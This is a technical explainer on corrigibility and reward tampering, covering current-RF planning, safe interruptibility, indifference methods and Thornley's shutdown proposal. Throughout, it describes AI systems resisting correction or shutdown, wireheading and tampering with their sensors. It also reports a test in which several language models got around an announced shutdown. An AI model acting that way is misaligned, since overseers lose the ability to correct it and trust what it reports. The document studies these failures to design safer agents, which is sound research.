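A direct learner may treat a correction as a mistake and ignore it, and sometimes it is right to do so. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over when it is driving too fast in snow but should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

In their model, a human who knows $\theta$ orders an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. They prove that the optimal robot obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it can use earlier orders to identify likely mistakes, and it never gets a lower expected reward than a blindly obedient robot. As it learns more about $\theta$, it comes to obey only optimal orders.

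These results are for robots whose model is correct. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots that considered the wrong number of features when judging actions. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the right model, and still did better than blindly obedient ones. Robots with missing features obeyed too little and sometimes did worse than if they had always obeyed. For example, a robot that judges routes only by the number of parcels delivered would treat an order to take a longer route as a mistake.

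As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggest that the robot obey every order for an initial period and check whether its model would have led it to follow a human's first order. If the model often fails this check, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, an initial period of ten orders helped robots whose models lacked features and did not hurt the others.

The check doesn't catch every error. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that mistakes two different actions for the same action. It believes that it predicts its user's orders perfectly, so it passes the check, and then it always performs the worse action.

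Carey's main example involves a simple programming error. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. In 10% of cases, the robot's reward function has the wrong sign and values the risky action at $2 + 52\theta$. That value is either 2 or 54, both more than 1, so the robot prefers the risky action whatever the human orders and whatever it believes about $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 1, the true result is −50. The sign is wrong and $\theta$ is 1 in 5% of cases, which lowers the average by 2.5, more than the robot can gain in the other 95%.

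Adding an off switch that the robot can reach after choosing the risky action does not help. The faulty robot values continuing at 2 or more and stopping at 0, so it can only interpret a shutdown order as a mistake. If designers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. The human then gets 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot finds a path that avoids the off switch, it takes it and the losses return.

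Carey chose these numbers to show that such a failure is possible, and they are not evidence of how common it would be. The example shows why the guarantee from Milli and colleagues gives little protection against programming errors. Their theorem requires correct beliefs about $\theta$, and a robot with the wrong reward function may never form them, however much feedback it gets. Carey recommends a small, separately verified shutdown module that works even if the rest of the system is faulty. In his later thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), he proves that a system will not harm its overseer if it is obedient and cautious and the overseer is vigilant.

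### What designers must settle in advance

Designers will probably discover errors in a default policy or a likelihood only after the agent has started work. These errors are hard to correct at that point because, as Armstrong and colleagues concede, a learning process that people can modify at run time is "almost certainly" riggable. They don't prove this, but people decide whether to modify the process partly by watching the agent, so the agent can influence their decision.

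Suppose the designers of the office robot reserve the right to start counting penalties for accidents in the future. The robot can then avoid the penalty by hiding the broken vase. If they try to prevent this by having the robot accept only the modifications they would have made under the default policy, the robot will ignore their correction for the same reason it ignored the user's complaint.

A strictly uninfluenceable process therefore best suits narrow tasks, where designers can permanently specify the source of the reward. It is much less suitable for an assistant that will spend years with people whose instructions nobody can anticipate. For such cases, Armstrong and colleagues suggest seeking compromises that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and modify.

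Everitt and colleagues propose keeping uninfluenceable learning but letting users replace the learning process if it causes problems. The agent would judge its plans by its current learning process and plan as if that process would never change, so it would have no reason to stop people from changing it. Users could then switch to a process that always returns the reward function the system is currently running, and the agent would no longer need to work out what anybody would have taught it.

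## How does an agent plan with the reward function it holds now?

Current-reward-function optimization, or *current-RF optimization*, judges every plan by the reward function that the system is running when the agent makes the plan. Suppose the agent is choosing an action at time $k$ and the episode ends at time $m$. A standard agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t),$$

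while a current-RF agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k).$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. The agent's actions may alter $\Theta_t$ before the state $S_t$ arrives, but they can't change $\Theta_k$, which is already set when the agent chooses. At the next time step, the agent scores its plans by $\Theta_{k+1}$, even if that differs from $\Theta_k$.

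In a hypothetical example, a cleaning robot has one action left. Its current reward function gives 6 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one. The robot can either clean the floor or install a new reward function that gives 10 to every state.

| Action | Resulting state | Standard objective | Current-RF objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean the floor | Clean floor | 6 | 6 |
| Install "always 10" | Dirty floor | 10 | 0 |

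The standard robot installs the new reward function. The current-RF robot cleans, because installing the new function would leave the floor dirty, and its current function gives a dirty floor 0 reward. Replacing a future reward function therefore earns the current-RF robot no reward in itself. It can still affect reward indirectly, since a robot with a different reward function may act differently later and bring about different states.

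In the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, the standard agent rewrote the parameters and brought in all three objects. Under the starting parameters, which favour rocks, that outcome is worth 2 − 1 = 1, while bringing in only the two rocks is worth 2. A current-RF agent therefore initially plans to fetch the rocks. It gains nothing by rewriting the parameters, but it still pursues the wrong goal. Whether it avoids the user who would correct it depends on how it predicts its own later actions.

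### Predicting states instead of rewards

A standard agent can plan with a model that predicts only rewards, including the 10 that follows the cleaning robot's rewrite. In their pseudo-code, Everitt and colleagues give the current-RF agent a model of states instead. In its simplest form, the agent plans like this:

1. For each candidate policy, it predicts the states that the policy would bring about.
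2. It uses the present reward function to score each predicted state.
3. It adds up the scores, averages them over the possible futures, and follows the policy with the highest result.

Step 2 requires *query access*, which means the agent can find out what reward the function would give for a state it has only imagined. In their blog post, Everitt and colleagues call this a slight change to the usual reinforcement-learning framework. In the gridworld, designers can provide query access by telling the agent how the parameter cells determine the reward.

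A planner has to score thousands of imagined states. A reward function written in code can do this, and so can a trained model of people's judgements, but a person with a reward button can't score that many. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes programmers who press a button whenever AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, does something they like. AIXI has to predict the presses, and a press counts the same whoever makes it, so once AIXI understands the situation, it has a motive to take control of the button.

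### From Gödel machines to self-modifying agents

The idea is older than its name. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. Its measure of success is a *utility function*, $u$, which does the same job as a reward function here. While one part of the program works on its task, another part searches for proofs. The machine carries out a rewrite only after proving that

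$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

Both sides use the present $u$. The machine may replace $u$, but only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. According to Everitt and colleagues, Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem of reward-function tampering, and this was his solution.

The protection covers only the utility function $u$, which Schmidhuber usually defines as the expected sum of the reward signals the machine will receive from its environment. Such a machine has no reason to adopt "always 10" as its utility function, but it would still gain by taking control of whatever sends the signals. Schmidhuber mentions environments in which the best policy is to repeat one "pleasure center-activating action" forever. In that case, the machine may delete most of its software, including the part that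 searches for proofs.

Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* describes an *observation-utility maximizer*, an agent that uses a utility function to score the whole history of actions and observations it predicts, instead of predicting a reward that arrives from outside. The agent can still learn what to value. *Embedded Agency* explains that it works with estimated utility functions from a prior that people have specified, whereas a reinforcement learner tries to predict a reward function that it treats as a black box.

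Dewey's value learners are not quite current-RF agents, because they plan for what they may learn on the way, as the direct learners of the previous section do. They weigh each candidate utility function by how probable it would be at the end of the predicted history. The forum post *value learners and wireheading* notes that if the probabilities are well-behaved, such an agent can't deliberately make one utility function more likely to be the true one. According to the post, this helps safety only if people understand and trust the overall function that scores the end of the history. The post also warns that an agent with a starting utility function and rules for updating it can develop in surprising directions, some of them close to *wireheading*, in which an agent seizes its own reward signal. A current-RF agent whose users keep revising its reward function is an agent of this kind.

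Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring made self-modification part of the formal model in two companion papers, also from 2011. In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, some of an agent's actions can change the program that chooses its later actions. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* considers environments that can read and rewrite the agent's program, and agents that can control their own inputs through a "delusion box". The delusion box undermined the utility functions of three of the four kinds of agent they considered, including the reinforcement learner, and only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved as expected.

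*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) addresses the delusion problem by defining utility in terms of the objects in the agent's learned model of its environment, whereas earlier definitions used its raw observations. The paper also proves that not modifying itself is an optimal policy for a certain self-modifying agent. This result is encouraging but limited, because an agent can have several optimal policies, and others may involve harmful changes.

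### Three agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gave a stronger result. In its model, the agent chooses at each time step an ordinary action and the utility function, $u_{t+1}$, that it will have at the next step. (In a second version, it chooses its next policy directly.) Every possible modification is always available. This is more freedom than a real agent could have, so a proof that an agent won't misuse it also covers agents with less.

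Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 reduces the weight of later ones. The designers judge the agent by its initial function, $u_1$, which the model assumes to be what they want. Write $h_j$ for the history up to time $j$. A *hedonistic* agent maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, u_{j+1}(h_j),$$

so each stretch of history gets its score from the utility function that the agent will have by then. An *ignorant* agent and a *realistic* agent both maximize the expected value of

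$$\sum_{j \ge t} \gamma^{\,j-t}\, u_t(h_j),$$

which uses the present utility function throughout. They differ in how they predict the history. The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, even if it has just replaced that policy. The realistic agent predicts the actions of the policies it will actually have.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that it is optimal for a hedonistic agent to always choose the utility function "1 for everything", which gives a total of $1/(1-\gamma)$, the highest that any policy can reach. At worst, such an agent cares only about its own survival. In their example, an agent plays chess through a text interface. It is supposed to submit moves such as "Knight F3", but a bug lets it submit a command that sets its utility to 1. After that, it has no reason to play well and only needs to make sure that nobody changes the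 function back.

The theorem for ignorant agents is that self-modification makes no difference to the value they calculate. Neither the agent's present utility function nor its beliefs about the world depend on modifications, and it predicts its future actions using its old policy. It therefore has no motive to seek or avoid self-modification, and may modify itself by accident, for example by damaging its own circuits. The name "ignorant" is slightly misleading, because an agent whose world model includes self-modification could still plan this way.

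If a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts also acts optimally according to $u_1$. The proof goes one step at a time. Suppose the agent's next policy would act worse than the original after some possible observation. Keeping the original policy would then do at least as well after every observation and strictly better after that one. Since the agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, keeping the original policy would have a higher expected value, so an optimal agent would not have chosen the other one.

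The realistic agent may still modify itself, for example to compute faster, but the modified agent performs just as well as measured by $u_1$. This holds for every optimal policy, whereas Hibbard showed only that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. The designers also don't need a utility function that punishes self-modification. But the guarantee applies only to situations the agent actually reaches, so a later policy may contain bad instructions for cases that should never arise.

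The cleaning robot can illustrate all three agents if it has two actions left and no discounting (these figures are again invented). The floor gets dirty after each step, so the robot has to clean twice. It can install the "always 10" reward function during the first cleaning without losing time, but it then has no reason to clean again, so it stops.

| Agent | Value of cleaning twice | Value of cleaning and installing "always 10" | What it does |
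| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 6 + 6 = 12 | 10 + 10 = 20 | Installs it |
| Ignorant | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 0 = 6 | Leaves its function alone |

The ignorant robot gets its second figure wrong because it doesn't foresee that the floor will be dirty at the end. Scoring plans by the present reward function removes the incentive to install "always 10", but only the realistic robot foresees the harm in doing so.

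The theorem about realistic agents depends on strong assumptions. The agent must already know which actions would modify it and how, and Everitt, Filan and colleagues list learning this as an open problem. A realistic agent may also remove features that its designers wanted to keep, such as exploration. Designers often make agents try random actions so that they don't get stuck with false beliefs about the world, but this usually lowers the agent's expected utility, so the agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

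The theorem also doesn't cover the information that the utility function receives. The chess player's original utility is the reward that the chess program reports. A realistic version of the player would leave that utility function alone but might alter the chess program to report wins. Everitt and Hutter (2016) address this problem in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent treats the reward signal as evidence about a utility function, and a constraint on its actions removes the incentive to corrupt that evidence.

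### One design under several names

Everitt returned to these agents in his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence*, where he called the general design *simulation optimization*. The name "current-RF optimization" came from the DeepMind paper on reward tampering, which appeared in 2019 and was revised in 2021. The names for the two ways of predicting later actions also changed. In the latest terms, TI stands for *time-inconsistency*, which means that an agent's preferred plan changes because its objective changes.

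| How the agent plans | 2016 paper | 2018 thesis | 2019 version | 2021 version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scores each state by the function running at that time | Hedonistic | – | Standard | Standard |
| Scores by the present function, and assumes that it will govern all later actions | Ignorant | Corruption unaware | TI-unaware | TI-ignoring |
| Scores by the present function, and predicts what later functions will make it do | Realistic | Corruption aware | TI-aware | TI-considering |

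The 2021 version itself equates the 2016 paper's realistic agent with the TI-considering agent, and the other two matches follow from the definitions. The 2016 assumption that beliefs and utilities don't depend on modifications reappears there as three conditions: the reward function must be private, uninformative and state-based.

The three-step procedure above describes a TI-ignoring agent, which never has to predict its future reward functions. A TI-considering agent has to predict those functions as well as the states, and it plans backwards. It starts with the last action and finds the best choice for every combination of state and reward function it might have by then. It then moves back one action at a time, using the choices it has already worked out to predict what it would do later. The rocks-and-diamonds gridworld has four possible reward functions, so the agent has to find the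 best action four times for every arrangement of the board.

The 2016 paper treated the ignorant agent's indifference only as a fault, because the agent could damage itself. The later paper treats this indifference as a possible advantage, because an agent with no reason to protect its reward function also has no reason to stop people from correcting it.

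## Will a current-reward-function agent resist having its reward function changed?

A current-reward-function agent has a reason to resist having its reward function changed if it predicts how it would act after the change, but not if it ignores the change when planning. The change matters to its plans only because the new function will determine its later actions.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with their rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. An agent that gets reward for rocks pushes them into the goal area for several time steps. Its reward function then changes to favour diamonds, and the agent removes the rocks to make room for them. Each move was right according to the reward function the agent had at the time, but the later moves undid the earlier ones. This is an example of time-inconsistency.

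### Two planning algorithms

A *TI-considering* agent predicts its later reward functions and plans backwards from its last decision. For each time step $k$, and for every state $s_k$, reward parameter $\theta_k$ and action $a_k$ that might occur there, it computes

$$Q^*(s_k, \theta_k, a_k) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=k+1}^{m} R(S_i; \theta_k) \,\Big|\, s_k, \theta_k, a_k, \pi^*_{k+1:m}\Big].$$

Here $\pi^*_{k+1:m}$ stands for the choices already worked out for the later time steps. The action with the highest $Q^*$ is the predicted choice for that combination of state and parameter.

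A planner with a fixed reward function can work backward, adding the next reward to the value it has already computed for the next step. A TI-considering agent can't do this, because its next self may value the same future differently. It can reuse only the predicted choices and has to score their results again using $\theta_k$. Everitt and colleagues therefore draw its causal influence diagram with a separate agent for each time step.

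At time $t$, a *TI-ignoring* agent computes, for each candidate policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=t+1}^{m} R(S_i; \theta_t) \,\Big|\, s_t, \pi\Big],$$

and takes the first action of the best policy. Then it starts again with whatever reward parameter it now has. It plans as if it would control every action until the end of the episode and would never see a later reward function. If its reward function does change, its later actions will follow the new one, and the plan it made will turn out to be a false prediction.

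### Three routes for one rock and one diamond

A small invented version of the gridworld shows how much the two algorithms' results can differ. The board has one rock and one diamond, and only objects in the goal area at the end count. The current reward function gives +1 for the rock and −1 for the diamond, and the intended one reverses these values. The agent first picks a route and then decides what to deliver. It can cross the cell that flips the diamond parameter, walk around the user, or walk past the user, who corrects both parameters. The route past the user is the shortest, and the agent breaks ties in score by taking the shortest route.

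The TI-considering agent first predicts what it will deliver in each case. If it has flipped the diamond parameter, both items will be worth +1 to it and it will deliver both. If it has avoided the user, it will deliver the rock, and if the user has corrected it, it will deliver the diamond. It then scores these outcomes with its current reward function.

| Route | What the agent later delivers | Score by a TI-considering agent | Score by a TI-ignoring agent | Score by the intended function |
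| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip the diamond parameter | Rock and diamond | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Avoid the user | Rock | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Pass the user | Diamond | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The TI-considering agent avoids the user, which is the worst of the three outcomes for the people it works for. The TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver the rock whichever way it goes, so all three routes score 1 and it takes the shortest. The user corrects it on the way, and it delivers the diamond. (A standard agent, which scores each route by the function it would have at the end, gets 2, 1 and 1 and flips the parameter.)

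Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusions for the full gridworld. An optimal TI-considering agent stays away from the user and the parameter cells and gathers rocks, while an optimal TI-ignoring agent does not avoid the user and ends up gathering diamonds. The second result depends partly on the map, because the user's cell is directly in front of the agent and going around it takes extra steps. If the user stood one cell to the side of the shortest route, a TI-ignoring agent would walk past and keep collecting rocks, since it has no reason to seek or avoid a correction.

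### Omohundro's argument and three assumptions

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that agents will want to preserve their reward functions, so that their future actions keep serving their present goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that the argument presumes an agent that takes its own time-inconsistency into account. The diagram of a TI-considering agent contains the path

$$A_1 \to \Theta_2 \to A_2 \to S_3 \to R_3,$$

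where $R_3$ is the reward by the present function. The agent can influence $\Theta_2$ in order to influence its own next action. For a TI-ignoring agent that path doesn't exist, because its plan treats $A_2$ as its own choice under the present function.

Other paths could still give either agent a reason to interfere. Ruling them out requires all three assumptions from the analysis of counterfactual agents for the TI-considering agent, but only two of them for the TI-ignoring agent.

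| Assumption | Exact meaning | Which agents need it | What can happen without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private | No direct effect of $\Theta_t$ on any state | Both | The agent rewrites its function to convince others that it will cooperate |
| State-based | The reward for time $t$ depends on $S_t$ and not on $\Theta_t$ | Both | A function that penalizes changes to itself makes the agent block corrections |
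| Uninformative | $P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t, \Theta_{1:t}) = P(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$ | TI-considering only | The agent changes its function to learn something from the user's reaction |

Everitt and colleagues describe the failures of privacy and uninformativeness. The penalty for changes to the reward function is an invented case, but a plausible one, since designers worried about tampering might add it as a safeguard. It would make even a TI-ignoring agent resist those changes.

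If all three assumptions hold, the only instrumental goal that a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it. Preserving it means only that every policy that is optimal under the new function is also optimal under the old one, so the agent would not object to doubling both parameters, for example. If the function is private and state-based, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental goal to influence it. This agent doesn't need the uninformativeness assumption because it plans as if it would never observe a later function, so it can't expect to learn anything from one.

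Everitt and colleagues don't expect the assumptions to hold fully in many settings. They suggest checking each assumption case by case, and say that the assumptions would have been easy to miss without the diagrams.

### What each kind of agent costs

A TI-considering agent protects whatever reward function it has. This is useful if the function is right, because the agent will guard it against faulty updates, malicious changes and its own accidents. But the agent will also resist having a wrong function corrected. Everitt and colleagues leave designers to decide whether protecting the function from accidents matters more than letting users change it.

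Designers have reason to start with a TI-ignoring agent, because they know least about the faults of a reward function when they first switch the agent on. If they later become confident in the reward function, they can replace the planner with a TI-considering one, and the TI-ignoring agent has no motive to stop them. A TI-considering agent would have a motive to resist being given a TI-ignoring planner, since its goals could then be changed.

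But a TI-ignoring agent wastes work. Suppose a robot sets out chairs in a hall every morning, and at noon the user always changes its reward function so that it stacks them. Even after seeing this a hundred times, the robot will set out the chairs again tomorrow, because it plans as if its reward function will stay the same. A TI-considering robot would foresee the change and lock the door at noon to keep the user out. Starting to stack in the morning would be more sensible, but neither robot does this. Everitt and colleagues count this kind of anticipation as the advantage of uninfluenceable learning, in which an agent can plan for what people will teach it.

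A TI-ignoring agent also doesn't protect its reward function. If the shortest route to the rock crossed the diamond parameter's cell, the agent would flip the parameter on the way and then deliver both items.

### When a correction takes time

An agent that ignores changes to its reward function can still have a reason to resist a correction because of its other effects. If the user has to stop the robot for ten minutes to install the new function, a TI-ignoring robot predicts the ten minutes of lost work and so has a reason to avoid the user.

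*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses this problem for agents that learn by trial and error. Its example is a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it indoors, so it earns nothing. If the robot treats these shutdowns as part of its task, a box from outside seems worth only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay inside.

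Their remedy is to treat the interruption as something that happens to the agent's behaviour and not to its environment. When the operator presses the button, the system makes the agent follow a separate *interruption policy*, such as standing still, so that from the learner's point of view it looks as if the agent had chosen to stand still. Write $I$ for the probability that the situation calls for an interruption and $\theta$ for the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The combined behaviour is

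$$\theta I \cdot \pi^{\text{INT}} + (1 - \theta I)\cdot \pi,$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's own policy. The agent is *safely interruptible* if $\pi$ still comes to be optimal for the task without interruptions, however often people have interrupted it. It acts as if nobody would ever interrupt it again.

An example from the paper shows how safe interruptibility differs from maximizing reward under interruptions. An agent can stay where it is and earn 0.9 per step, or travel back and forth between there and a second location and earn 1 per step. Each reward counts half as much as the one before, so travelling is worth $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \dots = 2$ and staying is worth 1.8. But at the second location, there is a probability of at least ½ that an interruption forces the agent to take an action that earns 0, which makes travelling worth less than 1.75. An agent that accounts for the interruptions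 therefore stays at the first location, where nobody will interrupt it, while a safely interruptible agent keeps travelling. Everitt and colleagues took the idea of TI-ignoring planning from this work.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that some common learning algorithms are safely interruptible. They prove a weaker version of the result for an idealized agent that can learn to act well in every deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They present this weaker result as a counterexample to the claim that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown.

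Their guarantees concern the long run. The probability $\theta$ has to start below 1 so that the agent can explore enough, and it rises to 1 only in the limit, so pressing the button early in training may have no effect. Everitt and colleagues also object that the definition describes how the agent ends up acting but doesn't spell out what this does to its incentives. Scheduled interruptions remain an open problem. If people stop a robot for an hour at two o'clock every night, it should not resist, but it should put down what it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong suspect this needs a completely different solution.

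### Paying the agent to be indifferent

An older way to get similar behaviour is to leave the agent's predictions alone and pay it for what it loses. In the version that Armstrong and O'Rourke give, the agent should maximize a reward function $R$ until time $t$ and another one, $R'$, afterwards. Just after the switch, it receives a one-off *corrective reward*

$$C = V^*(R) - V(R').$$

$V^*(R)$ is the most reward the agent could have expected after the switch if $R$ had stayed in place, and $V(R')$ is the reward it expects from $R'$. At the moment of the switch, its expected total is therefore $V(R') + C = V^*(R)$, the same as if nothing had changed. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for $R$ before the switch and optimally for $R'$ after it.

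The formula reproduces the TI-ignoring agent's scores for the three routes. On every route, the agent could still have expected 1 from its old function by delivering the rock. Its later function would give it 2 if it flips the diamond parameter and 1 if it either avoids or passes the user. The correction is therefore −1 for flipping the parameter and 0 for the other two routes, so each route comes to 1.

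The method also works on the wristband robot, which gave everybody an adult wristband so that it could sell more drinks. If the robot's reward switches from accuracy at the door to sales at the bar, the correction cancels whatever the robot would gain from the extra customers. It then gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and later serves anybody who wears one.

Corrective rewards have a weakness that TI-ignoring planning avoids. Deleting the correction would not change the agent's expected reward, so the agent has no incentive to preserve it. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full $V(R')$, which they expect to make the correction more stable without changing the agent's behaviour much.

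How the compensatory reward is calculated also matters. Carey examined a deliberately naive version for shutdown, in which an agent that shuts down gets whatever reward it expected *once it had reached the button*. This agent can still gain reward by taking a route that never reaches the button, or by modifying itself so that it has no button. In Carey's example, it lets people shut it down only because avoiding the button slightly reduces its reward. He suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

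### Tolerating correction and helping with it

Even perfect indifference is less than many researchers want. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Interruptibility*, describes the problem that Orseau and Armstrong solve as one part of *corrigibility*, the property of an advanced agent that allows its creators to correct what they see as their mistakes in building it. Nate Soares and colleagues set out four conditions for corrigible agents in 2015, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists. Such an agent

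- tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- does not try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves their ability to correct or shut down the system as it evolves.

A TI-ignoring agent tolerates changes to its reward function but has no reason to assist with them. It won't deceive people to protect its reward function, though it may deceive them if that helps with the task. If the radio that delivers its corrections breaks, the agent has no motive to repair it, and it may take the radio's battery if it needs one. It also has no reason to make its helpers correctable, so if it builds a second robot to fetch rocks, that robot may keep fetching them after a user corrects the first. Carey found the same gap in the naive payment scheme, which gives an agent no reason to preserve the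 shutdown mechanism in any subagents it creates. Armstrong and O'Rourke hope for research that goes beyond indifference and produces agents that actively help people find better rewards.

Designers could instead try to write a preference for accepting correction into the reward function. Thorstad argues that the usual case for expecting resistance overlooks this possibility. Self-preservation may serve one of an agent's goals, but the agent may also care about people's preferences, and that goal can outweigh the first. The example of the three routes partly supports his argument. With an extra penalty of 3 for dodging the user, the routes would score −3, −2 and −1 under the current reward function, and even a TI-considering agent would walk past the user and accept the correction.

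The penalty has to be in the reward function already, which is a problem because people correct a reward function when they got something wrong in it, and the penalty may be one of the errors. "Dodging" is also hard to define, since an agent can avoid a correction by hiding, flattering people or concealing its mistakes. Thorstad replies to worries of this kind that failing to do exactly what people want is still far from ignoring an emphatic request to stop. That seems right for catastrophes, which are his subject, but it is less reassuring about ordinary errors, such as a preference for rocks.

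### Ignoring the probability of shutdown

Exact indifference is also fragile. Elliott Thornley, who uses decision theory to design AI agents, proved a theorem that Thorstad discusses. Under six assumptions about how an agent forms preferences and plans, an agent that prefers any outcome in which it keeps running to one in which it is shut down will reliably prevent people from pressing the shutdown button, and an agent with the reverse preference will press the button itself. A compensating reward that is slightly too small or too large can therefore lead an agent to block its shutdown or cause it.

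Thornley's proposal from 2025 is to train agents that have no preference between running for a shorter or a longer time, however good or bad either prospect becomes. They have preferences only between courses of events that last equally long. Together with some further conditions, this yields an agent that maximizes expected utility but ignores the probabilities of being shut down at different times. Roughly, where an ordinary agent maximizes

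$$\sum_{l} P(l \mid \pi)\, \mathbb{E}[U \mid l, \pi],$$

with $l$ for the length of its run and $U$ for its utility, Thornley's agent replaces $P(l \mid \pi)$ with weights that its policy can't change.

Suppose a short run is worth 10 to an agent, a long run is worth 100, and the two are equally likely. Jamming the shutdown button reduces the agent's reward by 1 but raises the probability of a long run to 90%. An ordinary agent values jamming at $0.1 \cdot 9 + 0.9 \cdot 99 = 90$ and leaving the button alone at 55, so it jams the button. An agent that always gives each outcome a weight of one half values jamming at $\tfrac12 \cdot 9 + \tfrac12 \cdot 99 = 54$, which is less than 55, so it leaves the button alone.

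Like a TI-ignoring agent, this agent leaves the thing it might otherwise manipulate out of its planning. But it still plans for the short run to go well if it happens, so it has a reason to save its work early, a kind of preparation that a TI-ignoring agent neglects.

Thorstad's main objection is the loss of performance. He discusses an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds where a button extends the run. The agents learned to make short and long runs about equally likely and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each length. But a longer run often allows an agent to do more good. If a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100, an ordinary agent extends the run and collects 100, while a perfectly neutral agent averages 50.5. This gap grows without limit as the long run yields more coins. Thorstad notes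 that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this and distinguish their measure of usefulness from the total number of coins.

Whether the drawbacks are worth accepting depends on how strongly agents would resist otherwise, and Thorstad thinks the evidence is thin. In the most comprehensive test he found, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. Instructing them to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Thorstad stresses that this was a single task with little at stake. The test is also weak evidence about current-RF agents, because these models weren't built to plan with an explicit reward function.

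Thornley's proposal has a more direct limit when applied to correction, because changing an agent's reward function need not shorten its run. Given two runs of equal length, an agent that wants rocks still prefers the one in which nobody teaches it to want diamonds.

### Ignoring only changes to the learning process

Everitt and colleagues would combine uninfluenceable learning with a learning process that people can replace, so that an agent can prepare for corrections without resisting them. The agent predicts the feedback each plan would lead to and scores the plan by how its *present* learning process would interpret that feedback. It ignores only the possibility that people will replace the process.

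The robot in the hall could then use its learning process to infer from earlier days that the user wants the chairs stacked, so it would stack them in the morning. If the learning process starts to cause trouble, the user can replace it with one that always returns the running reward function, which makes the robot an ordinary TI-ignoring agent.

Programmers can easily confuse the two halves of this design when writing the code. Everitt and colleagues warn that programmers of a direct learner may be tempted to form a best guess of the intended reward function from the feedback so far, then score every simulated future by that guess. This accidentally produces a TI-ignoring agent, which has no reason to ask the user anything.

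Under the combination, the problems caused by ignoring a change come from changes to the learning process, and they should arise less often. The agent doesn't prepare for its learning process to be replaced, even when people have announced the replacement, and it doesn't guard the process against intruders or accidents. People also have to notice for themselves when the process has gone wrong, because the agent judges its plans by that same process and has no motive to report the fault.

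## What can still go wrong when the agent has no motive to change its reward function?

An agent that doesn't change its reward function can still feed that function false information. In the gridworlds so far, the reward function received the true state of the board. Most real reward functions depend on cameras and other sensors, which the agent may be able to influence.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a second rocks-and-diamonds gridworld. The agent sees only four cells, above and to the right of it, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One special cell adds a fake diamond to the view each time the agent visits it, and another adds a fake rock. The fakes stay in view as the agent moves, like pictures taped to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. The agent earns the most by collecting four fake diamonds and then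 walking to the goal area, where it can see up to four diamonds even though the board has only one.

Current-RF optimization doesn't prevent this. The agent predicts what it will observe, scores the prediction with its current reward function, and correctly concludes that four fakes score higher than one real diamond. Counterfactual reward learning fails the same way if the reward function people would have taught relies on the agent's camera.

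### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau studied a general version of the problem. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent directly modify its own inputs. At each time step, the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d$. The environment produces an observation $o^e$, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$. At first, $d$ leaves observations unchanged.

A reinforcement learner receives its reward, a number between 0 and 1, as part of its observation. It can therefore program the box to show a reward of 1 at every step, but first it has to become fairly confident that the box exists. Let $p$ be the probability it assigns to this, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $p$ per step, while ignoring it is worth at most $p\bar r + (1-p)$. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest when

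$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

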